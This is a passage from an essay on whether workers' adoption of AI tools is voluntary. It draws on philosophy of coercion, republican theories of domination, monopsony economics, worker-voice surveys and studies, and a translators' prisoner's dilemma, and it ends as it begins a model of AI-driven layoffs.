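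An alternative can also be acceptable on average but too risky. A referee gave Ehring a case in which 4 is the level of disaster and an alternative offers an 80 per cent chance of 5 and a 20 per cent chance of 1. Its average is 4.2, just above disaster, but the referee thought it too risky to count as a real way out. That seems right for someone with dependants. If an employee could refuse an AI tool by going freelance, but one in five freelancers lose their homes, her employer should not call freelancing an acceptable alternative based on average freelance earnings.

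### Ten people in a locked room

So far the question has been whether one worker can afford to refuse. Cohen thought that a group could be unfree even if each of its members was free. In *Does collective unfreedom matter?*, Schmidt retells the story Cohen used to explain this. Ten people are in a room whose only exit is a locked door. Any of them can use the one key, but the door will let only that person out before closing for good. Nobody tries to leave.

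Each of the ten is free to leave, because the key is within reach and no one is in the way. But each is free only because the other nine are staying, and the ten could not all leave even if they all wanted to. Cohen believed that workers under capitalism were in a similar position. Each could escape the working class, perhaps by starting a small business, because there were more ways out than people trying to take them, but he thought the class as a whole had no such freedom. *Are workers forced to sell their labor power?* (Cohen, 1985) defends the claim about individual workers against the philosopher George Brenkert, who had disputed it.

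The same pattern could arise with AI mandates. Suppose 400 claims handlers work for insurers that require an AI assistant, and one other insurer in the city does not. It has twelve vacancies, and only eight handlers dislike the assistant enough to apply. Any one of the 400 could still get a job there, so an employer can truthfully tell each handler that she could work elsewhere. But at least 388 would have to stay even if they all wanted to leave. By Olsaretti's definition, each handler who stays does so voluntarily, provided the other job is decent and she knows about it. That fairly answers any one handler's complaint, but it does not show that handlers in general could avoid the assistant if they wanted to.

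The comparison with the room fails in several ways. When one person leaves the room, everyone else is locked in, whereas a handler who changes jobs fills one vacancy and leaves eleven open. Schmidt makes a similar point about Cohen's workers, who do not normally take away everyone else's freedom when they move up. Cohen's door also never reopens, but if a hundred handlers applied, the exceptional insurer might expand or its rivals might drop their rule. People in the room can only stay or leave, while handlers can also try to change the rule at their current employer.

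It also matters whether people have a serious reason to want to leave. Without one, the fact that not everyone can leave is no ground for complaint. Schmidt quotes John Gray's best-known counterexample to Cohen, from *Against Cohen On Proletarian Unfreedom*. The subscribers to a telephone network cannot all make calls at the same moment, but nobody thinks the network makes them unfree. The handlers who cannot all escape the insurers' assistant are like the telephone subscribers if it only fills in addresses, but more like Cohen's prisoners if it records their faces all day.

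Matthew Kramer, in a reply Schmidt also discusses, objects to the room because nobody can leave without trapping the others, which makes the freedom to leave less valuable. Schmidt answers with a variation in which nine of the prisoners are guilty and would serve only their just sentences if left behind, while the tenth is innocent and would stay for life. The innocent prisoner would do no wrong by leaving but must wait two hours first, and in that time any of the others could leave and shut the door. Schmidt concludes that part of the problem is having one's freedom depend on what other people decide. Defenders of shared control at work develop this idea under the name of domination. In practice, a claims handler who could afford to refuse on Monday may be unable to on Friday because twelve colleagues applied first.

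### Grading the constraint

If freedom comes in degrees, assessing an AI mandate requires knowing what makes one constraint worse than another. The philosopher Matt Zwolinski proposes an answer in *Are Markets Coercive?*, his summary of a paper that appeared in May 2026. He opposes libertarians who say that voluntary exchange is by definition never coercive. He also opposes followers of the legal theorist Robert Hale, who argued in 1923 that property is coercive because the state enforces an owner's right to keep others out. Zwolinski replies that by Hale's reasoning, a person who keeps both her kidneys coerces the patient who needs one, and that if everything is coercive, calling a market coercive is no criticism of it.

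Zwolinski keeps Hale's broad definition but judges how much each case matters by how important the lost option is, what alternatives remain, and how directly one person controls another. A company town, where the only employer offers dangerous work at subsistence pay, does badly on all three. A city with many employers and unemployment insurance does much better, even though people there still have to work for a living. Zwolinski regards this as a better defence of markets than the libertarian one, because it explains why competition is preferable to monopoly. However, the defence depends on competition and a safety net.

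Zwolinski's approach would treat the same AI mandate differently in different places. A monthly quota of chatbot queries is a minor constraint in a city with many employers and a more serious one in a town with a single hospital. A headset that directs a warehouse worker's every movement would need more justification than a quota, even where jobs are plentiful, because it controls her more directly. He does not say how to weigh a highly intrusive tool that a worker can easily escape against a trivial one that she cannot, so two people who carefully examined the factors he lists could still reach different verdicts.

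### What makes refusal affordable

Bargaining power is the ability to get better terms, and it depends largely on how well each side would do without a deal. A worker's savings determine how long she can go without pay. If she spends $3,000 a month, $12,000 in the bank gives her four months to find another job, and $600 gives her six days. Another job offer helps even more, provided the new employer does not have the same rule. Many Americans get health insurance through their jobs, so a worker with a sick child may be unable to leave even if she has savings. A worker whose visa depends on her employer could lose her wage, her home and her right to stay in the country.

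A worker's ability to refuse also depends on how easily her employer can replace her. If replacing an engineer who refuses to use a coding assistant would take six months, her employer will probably let her work without it, but if it would take only days, she has little to bargain with.

Economists call an employer's power to set pay below the competitive level *monopsony*. In the textbook case there is only one employer, but Equitable Growth's *A primer on monopsony power* explains that difficulty in changing jobs can be enough, even where there are many employers. Caldwell, Dube and Naidu (2026), in *Monopsony Makes it Big*, attribute this power to the time and trouble of finding work, differences in what workers want from a job, and the concentration of jobs among a few employers. As an example of the second source, a father who must collect his children at three may have fifty employers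 in his city but only one who lets him leave in time. Equitable Growth's *Employer concentration suppresses wages for several million U.S. workers* describes several studies in which local labour markets with more concentrated employers had lower average wages.

A common measure of this power is how readily workers leave when pay falls. If a 1 per cent pay cut would eventually cost a firm 9 per cent of its workers, the *elasticity* of its labour supply is 9. In the standard model, with elasticity ε,

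wage = ε / (1 + ε) × the value of what an extra worker produces.

The American think tank CEPR calculates that an elasticity of 9 means a wage 10 per cent below the competitive level. It also cites studies of hospitals and schools that found elasticities under 2, which implies wages at least a third below that level. A worker who adds $30 an hour in value would earn $27 in the first case and no more than $20 in the second.

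The same elasticity gives a rough idea of how freely an employer could impose an unpopular tool. Suppose staff dislike an AI monitor as much as a 2 per cent pay cut, and respond in the same way. A firm with an elasticity of 9 would lose about one worker in six, and would have good reason to reconsider. With an elasticity of 2, it would lose about one in twenty-five.

Such figures are less secure than they look. In *Monopsony, Markdowns, and Minimum Wages*, Faia, Lochner and Schoefer (2026) tested the theory that employers use their power to hold pay below what workers produce. If the theory is right, the high minimum wage that Germany introduced in 2015 should have narrowed that gap where it forced firms to raise pay. The economists used a monopsony model to predict how much the gap would shrink, then estimated the actual change with a difference-in-differences method, which compares changes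 at firms more affected by a policy with changes at firms less affected. The gap shrank by only 0 to 25 per cent of the predicted amount.

Faia and colleagues suggest several explanations. Something other than monopsony may cause most of the gap, or economists may be measuring it badly. The minimum wage may have left many firms short of staff, or the standard model may be incomplete. Their result covers only part of the German labour market, and it does not show that workers there could easily leave. But it does mean that one cannot infer a worker's bargaining power from the difference between her output and her pay. To know whether she could refuse an AI tool, one has to look at her savings, her job offers and her legal position.

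### The same order given to two workers

A company orders two hypothetical analysts, Marta and Lin, to either use an AI assistant that records their screens or resign. Marta has eight months of savings and two good offers from firms that do not record anyone. Lin's visa depends on her job. If she left, she would have a few weeks to find another employer willing to sponsor her, and if the family had to go home, her son would lose his place at the local hospital treating him. Both dislike the assistant but stay.

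On the contract view, Marta's and Lin's cases are alike, because the employer has the same right to give each of them the order. By Olsaretti's definition, Marta uses the assistant voluntarily and Lin does not, since Lin stays to protect her son's treatment. Colburn would agree, since he counts serious harm to Lin's son as harm to Lin. But the visa alone does not settle whether Lin's use is voluntary. If she could return to a good job and a healthy family in Toronto, leaving might disappoint her greatly, yet her life there might still meet the standard of a decent life. Zwolinski would say that even then she was more constrained than Marta, and Ehring's talk of degrees suggests the same.

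Whether the employer wrongs Lin is a separate question. Bornschein discusses an example from the philosopher Gordon Barnes, in which a guide offers to let a traveller lost in the desert follow him out. The traveller has no alternative, but the guide does nothing unjust. Olsaretti agreed, and contrasted him with a guide who will help only if the traveller signs up to work for him for ten years at subsistence wages. That guide sets his terms so that the traveller is forced to accept them. Bornschein doubts that this second guide contributes to the forcing, because he did not get the traveller lost.

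Lin's employer resembles the first guide if he has a good reason for the recording and would have ordered it for a staff of people like Marta. He resembles the second if he chose it because he knew that people on visas would put up with it. In either case, he cannot cite Lin's staying as evidence that the assistant is tolerable, though he can fairly cite Marta's. He could also easily give Lin a real choice, for example by promising in writing that nobody on a visa will lose sponsorship for declining to be recorded. A government could do more by letting her change employers without losing her right to stay.

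Marta may still have valid complaints despite her good fortune. A thief who takes $10 from a millionaire wrongs him even though he can easily afford the loss. Similarly, if the quota worker could pay her fine every month and live decently, she submits her queries voluntarily in Olsaretti's sense, but she can still object to a deduction that her contract does not allow. Whether she can afford to refuse affects how far her compliance counts as acceptance, but her employer still needs a right to impose the penalty. The banned-tool worker can likewise object to the rule against her chatbot, which may be unreasonable even if three other firms would hire her tomorrow.

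### Adoption that only looks free

Because this view depends on a worker's alternatives, it also applies where nobody has given an order. The translator uses machine translation non-voluntarily if she does so only because she could not otherwise pay for food and rent. No single client forces her, and competition among translators may have lowered rates as much as any client did. On Olsaretti's account, a choice can be non-voluntary without anyone being to blame. The account implies that the translator should not have to bear the burdens alone just because she chose the software herself, but it leaves open who should share them.

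An optional tool can raise the same doubt. Suppose Lin's manager had told the team that using the assistant was entirely up to them, but that he would be interested to see who did. Marta might ignore it. Lin might install it that afternoon because she cannot risk his holding a refusal against her. If her employer then counted who had adopted the tool, he would learn very little about whether Lin wanted it.

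The account has more trouble with pressures that build slowly. A worker who buys her own chatbot subscription may fear that in five years nobody will hire a person who cannot use one. Colburn discusses a heavy drinker who gives up because drinking will eventually kill him. He calls this choice voluntary because one more drink probably would not be fatal, and he thinks a long-term choice is non-voluntary only if the step the person takes now is non-voluntary. By that reasoning the worker also acts voluntarily, since she could skip the chatbot today and still have her job tomorrow. But that could be true every day for five years, and she could still be unemployable at the end. Colburn's rule suits the drinker better because he is better off for stopping, while the worker may be giving up a way of working that she valued.

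None of this shows that most people who take up AI unprompted are under duress. On Colburn's account, a person acts non-voluntarily only if the lack of a decent alternative is her sole reason for acting. A translator who needs the software to make a living, but would use it anyway for the dull parts of an instruction manual, uses it voluntarily. An observer would have to ask both her and a colleague who hates the software to tell them apart, and neither has much reason to be frank with a client.

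## The view that workers' shared control matters more than individual choice

The optional-tool worker may ignore her company's AI assistant and loses nothing if she does. On both earlier views, there is little wrong with her position. But her employer could make the assistant compulsory at any time without asking anyone, and some philosophers think this power already makes her unfree, even if he never uses it.

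They call themselves republicans, after the Roman republic, not the American party. Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) is the best-known modern statement of their position. Pettit defines freedom as the absence of *domination*, which means being subject to another's power to interfere at will, whether or not the power is used. His standard example is a slave whose kindly master never interferes. This slave would be free if freedom meant only that nobody interferes, but he is unfree on Pettit's definition, because he can do as he likes only while his master's good mood lasts and must take care not to upset him.

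For Pettit, a power to interfere dominates only if it is arbitrary, meaning that nothing forces the person who holds it to take account of the people it affects. A hypothetical nurse works at a hospital that requires an AI note-taker. The nurses on her ward tried it for two months, got the hospital to delete recordings after a week, voted for it and can reopen the agreement every year. Although she has to use the tool, republicans would say that she is freer than the optional-tool worker, because the hospital cannot change the terms on its own.

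Liberal philosophers such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reply that they can explain the same worry by the probability of interference. If there is a 2 per cent chance that the employer will impose the assistant, the worker is slightly less free than if there were no chance. Republicans answer that the chance may be low only because she takes care to please him. This is a good answer when she does take such care, but a weaker one when the tool is trivial and she never thinks about it.

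### From the state to the workplace

Elizabeth Anderson applied these ideas to employers in *Private Government* (2017). She calls a firm a government because it gives orders and punishes disobedience, and a private one because it is not accountable to the people it governs. Her examples include Apple's shop workers, who queued without pay while the company searched their bags. She accepts the economists' explanation of why firms need someone to give orders, but points out that it does not explain why that person's authority should reach so far or go unchecked. An office may need one person to choose the customer database, but that does not mean the same person should decide, with no appeal, whether to use software to infer the staff's moods.

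Nien-hê Hsieh's *Rawlsian Justice and Workplace Republicanism* (2005) makes a more modest proposal, under which workers need not run the firm but must be able to contest its decisions, and management must respond. The call-centre worker could then challenge her score before someone with the power to change it. Software can make such challenges harder. Place (2025), in *Can Political Liberals Have a Coherent Position on AI and Work?*, observes that a factory worker can complain to her manager or to his superiors, whereas workers managed by an algorithm may never see who controls them.

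Alex Gourevitch goes further in *Labor Republicanism and the Transformation of Work* (2013), which revives the ideas of the Knights of Labor, a nineteenth-century American workers' organisation. The Knights thought that people without property had to work for some employer, so changing jobs only changed their master, and they wanted workers to own firms cooperatively. This domination comes from the economic system as well as from any one boss, so it could apply to the translator, who has no boss. Pettit disagrees because he thinks only an agent can dominate. On his account, a market can leave the translator with poor options without dominating her.

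Domination can also explain what is wrong in Cohen's locked room. Any prisoner could trap the other nine, so each is under the power of the others. This explanation doesn't assume that a group has a freedom beyond that of its members. It applies even though the prisoners have equal power, because each can still trap the rest.

The explanation fits the prisoners better than the insurers' claims handlers. Pettit distinguishes freedom that depends on whether others want me to have it from freedom that depends on what they decide about their own affairs. A prisoner could shut the others in on purpose. The twelve handlers who take the last vacancies only want new jobs, so by Pettit's distinction they do not dominate the colleague who applies too late. Her insurer does dominate her, because it can impose the assistant on her.

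### The machine and the terms of its use

Workers can object to an employer's power over a machine without objecting to the machine. The historian Eric Hobsbawm argued in *The Machine Breakers* (1952) that many of the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machinery in the 1810s, did not hate technology, although they are now known for it. The stocking-makers of the East Midlands attacked knitting frames of a type that their trade had used for generations. They wanted concessions on wages and other matters when trade unions were illegal, and Hobsbawm called their method "collective bargaining by riot".

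Other workers did oppose new machines, but even they could be selective. Hobsbawm describes Lancashire rioters of the late 1770s who spared spinning jennies with up to twenty-four spindles, which suited a cottage, and smashed larger ones, which suited only a factory. Both sizes spun in much the same way, but the larger ones moved the work out of the spinner's home and into a building that somebody else controlled. The Yorkshire cloth-finishers come closer to the popular picture, because they destroyed shearing frames that did the skilled work they lived by.

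The quota worker might likewise enjoy using the chatbot and object only to the fine. One way to tell whether a worker objects to the tool itself or to its terms is to ask if she would accept it under different ones, for example if the company deleted the log or shared out the time the tool saved. Bargaining can settle a dispute over terms, but it can do little for someone who would refuse AI altogether, such as a worker with a religious objection.

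### Mardosas's three tests

Workers who have a say over AI tools still have to decide which ones to accept. Mardosas (2024), in *Automation and Workplace Democracy*, offers three tests for whether automation is desirable.

The *autonomy* test concerns whether workers can make decisions and have the information to make them well. A delivery app that dictates every task and its pace fails the test, though the data it gathers could pass if the riders controlled that data and used it to divide up the work. Mardosas also cites the philosopher Andrea Veltman, who thinks autonomy during work matters no less than autonomy in choosing a job. If she is right, a freely signed contract does not settle how much say a worker should have afterwards.

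The *recognition* test draws on Axel Honneth's theory that people need others to value their particular skills. Automation fails this test when it breaks skilled work into fragments that anyone could do, but passes when it takes over dull tasks so that people can do more creative ones. The *meaningful work* test concerns whether workers can negotiate how they do their tasks. The same machine can pass this test if the workers decide which technologies to introduce and where, or fail it if managers install the machine without regard to what the workers know and need. Mardosas would extend workers' control to the design of the machines.

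These tests can conflict. Suppose the translators in a large company vote for software that drafts every text, because they can then go home at three. They made the decision themselves and could reverse it, which counts in the software's favour on the first and third tests. But they now spend their days correcting a machine, and nobody admires their translations any more. Mardosas would have workers resist automation that restricts autonomy, recognition or meaning, so failing one test seems enough to condemn the software, even though the translators voted for it. The tests work better as questions for the translators to discuss before they vote.

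### How much say workers have and want

Most American employees think they should have more influence over technology than they do. *The American Job Quality Study* (2025), by Gallup, the non-profit Jobs for the Future and others, surveyed 18,429 workers in January and February 2025. Gallup's *Employees With Influence on Tech Adoption Are More Satisfied* reports that, in this survey, 12 per cent of employees had a lot of influence over the adoption of new technology and 25 per cent had some. Asked how much they and their co-workers should have, 29 per cent said a lot and 42 per cent said some.

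Overall, 55 per cent of employees had less say over technology than they thought they should, which the researchers call a *voice gap*. The figure was 61 per cent among employees whose work was monitored "a lot" by technology, compared with 45 per cent among those whose work it did not monitor. In the same survey, 71 per cent agreed that they could decide how to do their work. This group must overlap with the 55 per cent, so at least roughly a quarter of employees can decide how to do their work but have less say over technology than they think they should.

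Employees with more say over technology also liked their jobs more. Of those with a lot of influence, 58 per cent rated their job at least 8 out of 10, compared with 24 per cent of those with none. The figure was 28 per cent among people with a voice gap and 46 per cent among those without one.

A *cross-sectional* survey like this one, which collects all its answers at a single time, cannot show that influence makes people satisfied. A good employer may both pay well and listen. Senior staff may have both more influence and better jobs, and people who like their jobs may rate their own influence more highly. In *The Worker Voice Gap*, Hertel-Fernandez and Kochan (2026) found that larger voice gaps still went with lower satisfaction after they adjusted for industry, occupation and many other characteristics of workers and jobs. Those adjustments rule out some explanations, but not unmeasured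 differences, such as having a bad manager.

In the 2026 edition of Gallup's *The American Job Quality Study*, 52 per cent of employees who use AI at least weekly have "quality jobs", a rating based on pay, safety, voice and other conditions, compared with 32 per cent of those who never use it. Jones (2026), in *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed*, describes AI users as more likely to hold quality jobs already, so the gap does not by itself show that AI improves jobs. More than 11,000 people answered in both years, so researchers can now check whether workers become more satisfied after they gain influence. This would rule out lasting differences between people as an explanation, although a promotion could still bring a worker more influence and more pay at once.

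These figures also cannot measure domination. The survey asked how much influence "you, or you and your coworkers collectively" have, so a well-connected individual and a member of a strong union could give the same answer. And a worker who has no influence and wants none has no voice gap, though Pettit would compare her to the slave who is content with his master. The gap can also grow as workers organise. Hertel-Fernandez and Kochan found larger gaps over technology among workers with a union than among those without one, partly because the unionised workers wanted more input.

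### What happens when workers get a formal say

Economists have disagreed about whether *collective voice*, meaning workers' shared say over decisions through a union, works council or vote, makes employers more or less likely to buy new technology. It might discourage them, because consultation takes time and workers could demand a share of the gains once employers have paid for the machines. It might also encourage them, if workers with a voice share what they know and agree to retrain.

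The best causal evidence comes from Italy, where employees have the right to set up a representative body in firms with more than 15 employees. Firms just above that size should otherwise resemble firms just below it, so a sudden difference in technology suggests that representation is the cause. Belloc, Burdin and Landini (2023), in *Advanced Technologies and Worker Voice*, found that representation raised the acquisition of advanced digital tools, such as big-data analytics, by 6 percentage points. It had no significant effect on robots, increased training and did not change the make-up of the workforce. The results depend on how the economists set up the analysis, and they apply to small firms near the cut-off, where other Italian regulations also change. Still, they do not support the fear that representation keeps technology out.

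Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker (2025), in *Organized Labor Versus Robots?*, studied how robots affected German workers. Employees in German plants with at least five permanent staff may elect a works council, which has legal powers over matters such as dismissals and monitoring. The economists compared workers at plants that installed their first robots between 2015 and 2018 with similar workers at other plants, separately for plants with and without a council. Robots made production workers about 4 percentage points more likely to keep their jobs, but only in plants with a council. Those plants were no less likely to adopt robots, and they bought better ones and trained more of their staff. Their lead in the share of workers trained grew from about 5 percentage points to about 15 as they introduced the robots.

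Employees have to take the initiative to set up a council, so plants that have one may differ from others in ways that matching does not catch. Other German evidence is less favourable to councils. *Do German Works Councils Counter or Foster the Implementation of Digital Technologies?* uses survey data from 2016 and finds that plants with councils had less digital technology, except where much of the work was physically demanding. *Contested Transparency*, a study of more than 21,000 European workplaces, links worker representation to greater use of digital monitoring and finds the same effect around a legal size cut-off. Workers may accept monitoring when their representatives can limit what managers do with it, or the representatives may give in too easily.

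These economists studied robots and data analytics, not chatbots, and none set out to measure domination. Their work mainly addresses the practical objection that workers with a say would block useful technology. Another practical objection, that many workers have no union through which to share control, is harder to answer in the United States. The Roosevelt Institute's *A Call for Proactive, Worker-Powered AI Governance* lists legal services, finance and office administration among the sectors most exposed to AI and least unionised. American Compass, a conservative think tank, argues that traditional unions can do little because they have nearly vanished from the private sector and because new tools tend to affect a whole sector at once. Equitable Growth (2026) is more hopeful, and presents survey evidence that union coverage may help protect workers of colour, who are disproportionately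 subject to automated management.

### The worker who loses the vote

Suppose forty call-centre workers vote 31 to 9 to accept scoring software in return for a pay rise. One of the nine has a strong accent, and the software gives her lower scores because of it. Her employer could already impose the software on her before the vote, and now he can do so with the support of 31 of her colleagues.

A defender of majority rule can tell an outvoted worker that she had an equal vote and may win the next one. This is a fair reply if she dislikes the colour of the screen, but a poor one if she is the only worker with her accent and could lose every time. The reply also fails if the employer owes each worker a duty not to analyse her voice, because her colleagues cannot waive that duty for her. Their vote can settle only matters that the employer could otherwise have decided alone.

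Republicans have a better reply, since Pettit's account of freedom requires that people be able to contest decisions that ignore their interests, even decisions that a majority supports. The call-centre agreement would then have to let her appeal a bad score to a human reviewer, and it would have to ban some uses of the software however many people voted for them. This answers most of her complaint, but only by giving her rights against her colleagues, so shared control cannot simply replace individual protection.

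Some of the people harmed by a workplace's AI tools have no vote on them, such as job applicants and freelancers. Shared control may also benefit some employees more than others. Findeisen and colleagues found that German works councils prevented wage losses for the workers most threatened by robots, but limited the earnings gains of staff outside production. One can defend that as fair, but office workers whose pay rose less might disagree.

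### Leaving or speaking up

Robert Taylor argues in *Exit Left* (2017) that republicans should rely more on making it easy for workers to leave. An employer whose staff can walk into equally good jobs has little power to abuse. A worker can leave without first winning a vote, so she isn't at the mercy of her boss or her colleagues. Taylor wants governments to promote competition and to give people the money and training they need to move.

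Suppose leaving would cost a worker $8,000 in lost pay and moving expenses. Her employer can then impose burdens she would pay up to about $8,000 to avoid before she has reason to leave. Taylor's policies would reduce the cost of leaving. Collective voice instead restricts what the employer may do to someone who stays.

The German study gives some support to both approaches. Works councils improved workers' chances of keeping their jobs only where firms could easily replace them. Where replacements were hard to find, firms kept similar shares of their workers with or without a council, as Taylor might expect. Collective voice helped the workers with the least power of their own keep their jobs, but it may not work the same way for decisions about tools.

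Most Americans in bad jobs do not leave quickly. In Jobs for the Future's *The American Job Quality Study* (2026), 15 per cent of employees who lacked a quality job in 2025 had a different employer a year later, compared with 8 per cent of those who had one. Some of the rest may have been happy enough to stay, and others may have had nowhere better to go. Leaving also does little good when every employer in the trade buys the same software. Being able to leave probably protects Marta better than a say at work would, because she has savings and two job offers. Lin needs a say where she already works, since her visa and her son's treatment depend on her job.

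### Should the law promote a contested ideal?

A worker may not want shared control. Place writes as a political liberal, who thinks the state should use its power only for reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept, whatever their idea of a good life. He thinks many arguments about AI at work fail this test because they rely on disputed ideals of autonomy. He discusses food-delivery riders who value the freedom their work gives them, and a researcher who heard riders say this but called their sense of autonomy an illusion. A government that banned their kind of work in the name of autonomy would be overruling the riders about their own lives.

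This criticism damages Mardosas's tests more than Pettit's argument, which concerns power rather than what makes work worthwhile. Place himself finds arguments from domination less objectionable. He still thinks some people would reasonably accept having no say in return for higher pay or fewer meetings, and that the state should let them.

Place still thinks the state should act, because everyone has an interest in being able to form and revise her own plans, and a worker cannot do this if every job open to her puts her under someone else's control. He therefore proposes a guaranteed minimum income, probably a basic income, so that people can turn jobs down. He also wants a right to a voice at work, legal means of challenging algorithmic decisions, and support for workers who want to own a business together. He would not force anyone to join a union or require every workplace to be democratic.

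Much of this is compatible with Hsieh's right to contest decisions, but less of it is compatible with the Knights of Labor's hope of replacing wage labour with cooperatives. But when a tool covers a whole workplace, it is hard for a worker to trade away her say. If she skips the meeting, she still gets the software her colleagues approve. And if enough of them trade their say for money, there may be no works council left for those who wanted one. A right that each worker may leave unused, but that nobody can sell permanently, would respect most of the preferences Place wants to protect.

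### What shared control would change

An employer's announcement that an AI assistant is optional is not enough to secure a worker's choice, because he can withdraw it. He would have to bind himself, for instance through a collective agreement that he cannot change alone. Hollywood's screenwriters won terms on AI through such an agreement in 2023. Until he does, how serious her complaint is depends on what he could do to her. She is hardly unfree because he could make a spellchecker compulsory, but her complaint is more serious if he could start using the log of her queries tomorrow to choose whom to dismiss.

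The call-centre worker has the most to gain from shared control. Individual choice would help her little, because a private deal for one worker would not change the system that ranks them all. A shared agreement could set what the software measures, and a right of appeal would protect her if the others agreed to something that harmed her. The quota worker and her colleagues could keep the chatbot and negotiate an end to the fine.

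Shared control might not help the worker with dyslexia whose employer banned her AI tool. Her colleagues could also vote for the ban, perhaps because they are tired of reading machine-written email, and she would still need a personal right to an adjustment for her dyslexia. The freelance translator has no workplace to vote in. She could join other freelancers in demanding better rates, but competition law in many countries may treat that as price-fixing.

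## The view that consequences matter more than who chose

People who judge AI tools by their consequences care mostly about the results, and care who chose a tool only so far as that changes what happens. A vote among workers can turn out as badly as an order from a manager. Call-centre staff might approve software that bores them and puts a third of them out of work within a year, while a tool imposed without consulting them might spare them the dullest hours of the day.

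Letting workers choose their tools is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good outcome. Suppose a hospital laundry, without consulting its staff, orders them to pass every sack of linen under a camera that detects needles, and gives a warning to anyone who skips the camera. Needle injuries fall from twelve a year to one. Now suppose a junior accountant buys her own chatbot subscription and lets it reconcile the accounts. After two years she can no longer find an error without it, and her firm has stopped hiring trainees because she does their work along with her own.

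Letting workers choose their tools can be worthwhile even if good outcomes are possible without it and not guaranteed by it. People have good reason to install smoke alarms, for example, though an alarm is neither necessary nor sufficient for surviving a fire. Workers often know better than their managers which parts of a job waste time, so letting them choose may usually lead to better tools. Someone who cares about consequences can therefore support choice as a fairly reliable method, while giving it up where it fails.

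Anyone who holds this view also needs a standard of good consequences that does not already depend on choice. Many economists measure well-being by how far people get what they prefer, and infer their preferences from what they choose. By that measure, a tool that a worker chose is good for her almost by definition. But someone may work in a sweatshop because she has no alternative, and may eventually want little more than it gives her, even though her life is not going well. The view is more plausible if it counts things like health, free time and work worth doing. When John Maynard Keynes predicted in 1930 that people would work fifteen hours a week by 2030, he said more about the free time they would gain than about those who would miss their work.

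### What the tool leaves for people to do

*The Ethical Implications of Artificial Intelligence (AI) For Meaningful Work* (Bankins and Formosa, 2023) gives five criteria for meaningful work. A worker should complete whole pieces of work and not just fragments (*task integrity*), use and develop a range of skills, see that her work benefits somebody, have some say in how she does it without intrusive surveillance, and feel that she belongs among her colleagues.

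When AI takes over some of a worker's tasks, the effect on her depends on what she does instead. If software shortlists job applicants for a recruiter and she spends the extra time interviewing them, she may lose nothing. If she spends it booking rooms, she has lost a skilled part of her job and may in time lose the judgement it required.

AI can also help people do their existing jobs better. Bankins and Formosa mention Corti, which analyses emergency calls and advises the operator how serious the caller's condition is, while the operator still does the whole job.

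Other workers end up looking after the machine, which can be better or worse than their old jobs. Training an AI system and explaining its results to colleagues take a wide range of skills, while labelling thousands of images for it takes few. Even the better jobs can have drawbacks. Metro drivers who moved to supervising driverless trains gained broader duties but found their work less significant, because they were no longer directly responsible for passengers' safety.

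The same software may improve one job and spoil another. A program that assesses every call in a call centre may seem intrusive to the operators but give their trainers better information and more interesting work. Bankins and Formosa note that the benefits of AI tend to go to people who already have skilled, well-paid jobs.

Mardosas's tests, described earlier, depend heavily on whether workers control the technology. Under Bankins and Formosa's criteria, a worker can still gain a good deal from a tool she has no say over, although her lack of say counts against the tool on the criterion of autonomy. They think employers have a strong reason to offer meaningful work, but that other considerations, such as large benefits to customers, can outweigh it. Their paper is conceptual, so it explains how a tool could improve or degrade a job, but not how often either happens.

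For *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked 202 American workers about 171 tasks they knew well. Workers associated more creativity, happiness and freedom with the tasks that AI could more plausibly perform or speed up. Tasks less exposed to AI involved more emotional awareness and personal contact. The researchers then used language models to extend the ratings to 10,131 tasks, so most of those ratings are predictions of what workers would say. A task's exposure to AI also does not show that any employer will automate it. Still, the findings cast doubt on the assumption that AI will mostly take over drudgery. They also give someone who cares only about consequences a reason to let workers decide which tasks to hand over, since workers are likely to keep the ones they enjoy.

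### Two translators and their clients

An *external effect* is a cost or benefit of a choice that falls on people who did not make it. Suppose Ines and Tomas are the only translators of a certain kind of manual. Without translation software, each translates 1,000 words a day at 10 cents a word and earns $100. With it, either could translate 2,000 words a day. If only Ines adopts it, she lowers her rate to 6.5 cents to find enough work and earns $130. Tomas has to match her rate and loses a few jobs, so he earns $60. If both adopt it, the rate falls to 4.25 cents and each earns $85.

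| | Tomas works unaided | Tomas adopts the software |
|---|---|---|
| Ines works unaided | Ines $100, Tomas $100 | Ines $60, Tomas $130 |
| Ines adopts the software | Ines $130, Tomas $60 | Ines $85, Tomas $85 |

Ines earns more with the software whatever Tomas does. If he works unaided, it raises her daily earnings from $100 to $130, and if he adopts it, from $60 to $85. Tomas is in the same position, so both adopt it and each earns $15 a day less than if neither had. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*. Nobody gave an order and neither translator miscalculated, but each ignored the loss to the other. If Ines adopts first, Tomas loses $40 a day, and when he follows, she loses $45. Unlike Cohen's ten prisoners, who could not all leave their room, Ines and Tomas could both keep working unaided if each could rely on the other to do so.

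Now suppose that clients want a lot more translation, so that when both translators adopt the software the rate falls only to 5.5 cents and each earns $110. Each translator still earns more by adopting it, whatever the other does, because $130 is more than $100 and $110 is more than $60. But this time both end up $10 better off. Whether the software leaves them richer or poorer depends on how much more translation clients buy when it gets cheaper, so someone could not tell which would happen by watching them sign up or asking whether they had done so freely.

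The clients gain in either case. They used to pay $200 a day for 2,000 words. At 4.25 cents a word, the same amount costs $85, which saves them $115, and they buy another 2,000 words that they could not afford before. The two translators together lose $30 a day. If the quality is as good, the clients could compensate them in full and still be at least $85 better off. A pact between Ines and Tomas to work unaided would therefore help them both but do more harm than good overall, unless a dollar matters roughly four times as much to a translator as to a client. That might be true if the clients are large manufacturers and Tomas is behind on his rent.

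Lower-quality work may be another external effect. In *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, Hila (2026) makes a theoretical argument that people who sensibly delegate work to AI can together create a prisoner's dilemma that lowers the standards of knowledge they all share. For example, Ines might save an hour a day by not checking the software's technical terms. One wrong term does little damage, but if every translator skips the check, the glossaries they all consult fill up with mistakes. Hila suggests that people set common rules and hold each other to them, which no translator can do alone.

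### The same dilemma among firms

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) describes a similar dilemma among employers. When a firm replaces its staff with AI, the laid-off workers have less to spend, so other firms lose sales.

In their model, N identical firms each decide what share α of their tasks to automate. A person does a task for a wage w and AI does it for a lower cost c, so automating it saves s = w − c. Each further task is harder to hand over than the last, and k measures how quickly this difficulty grows. Workers spend a fraction λ of their income on the sector's products. A fraction η of the income that displaced workers lose is made up by new jobs or benefits. Each automated task therefore costs the sector this much in sales:

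ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

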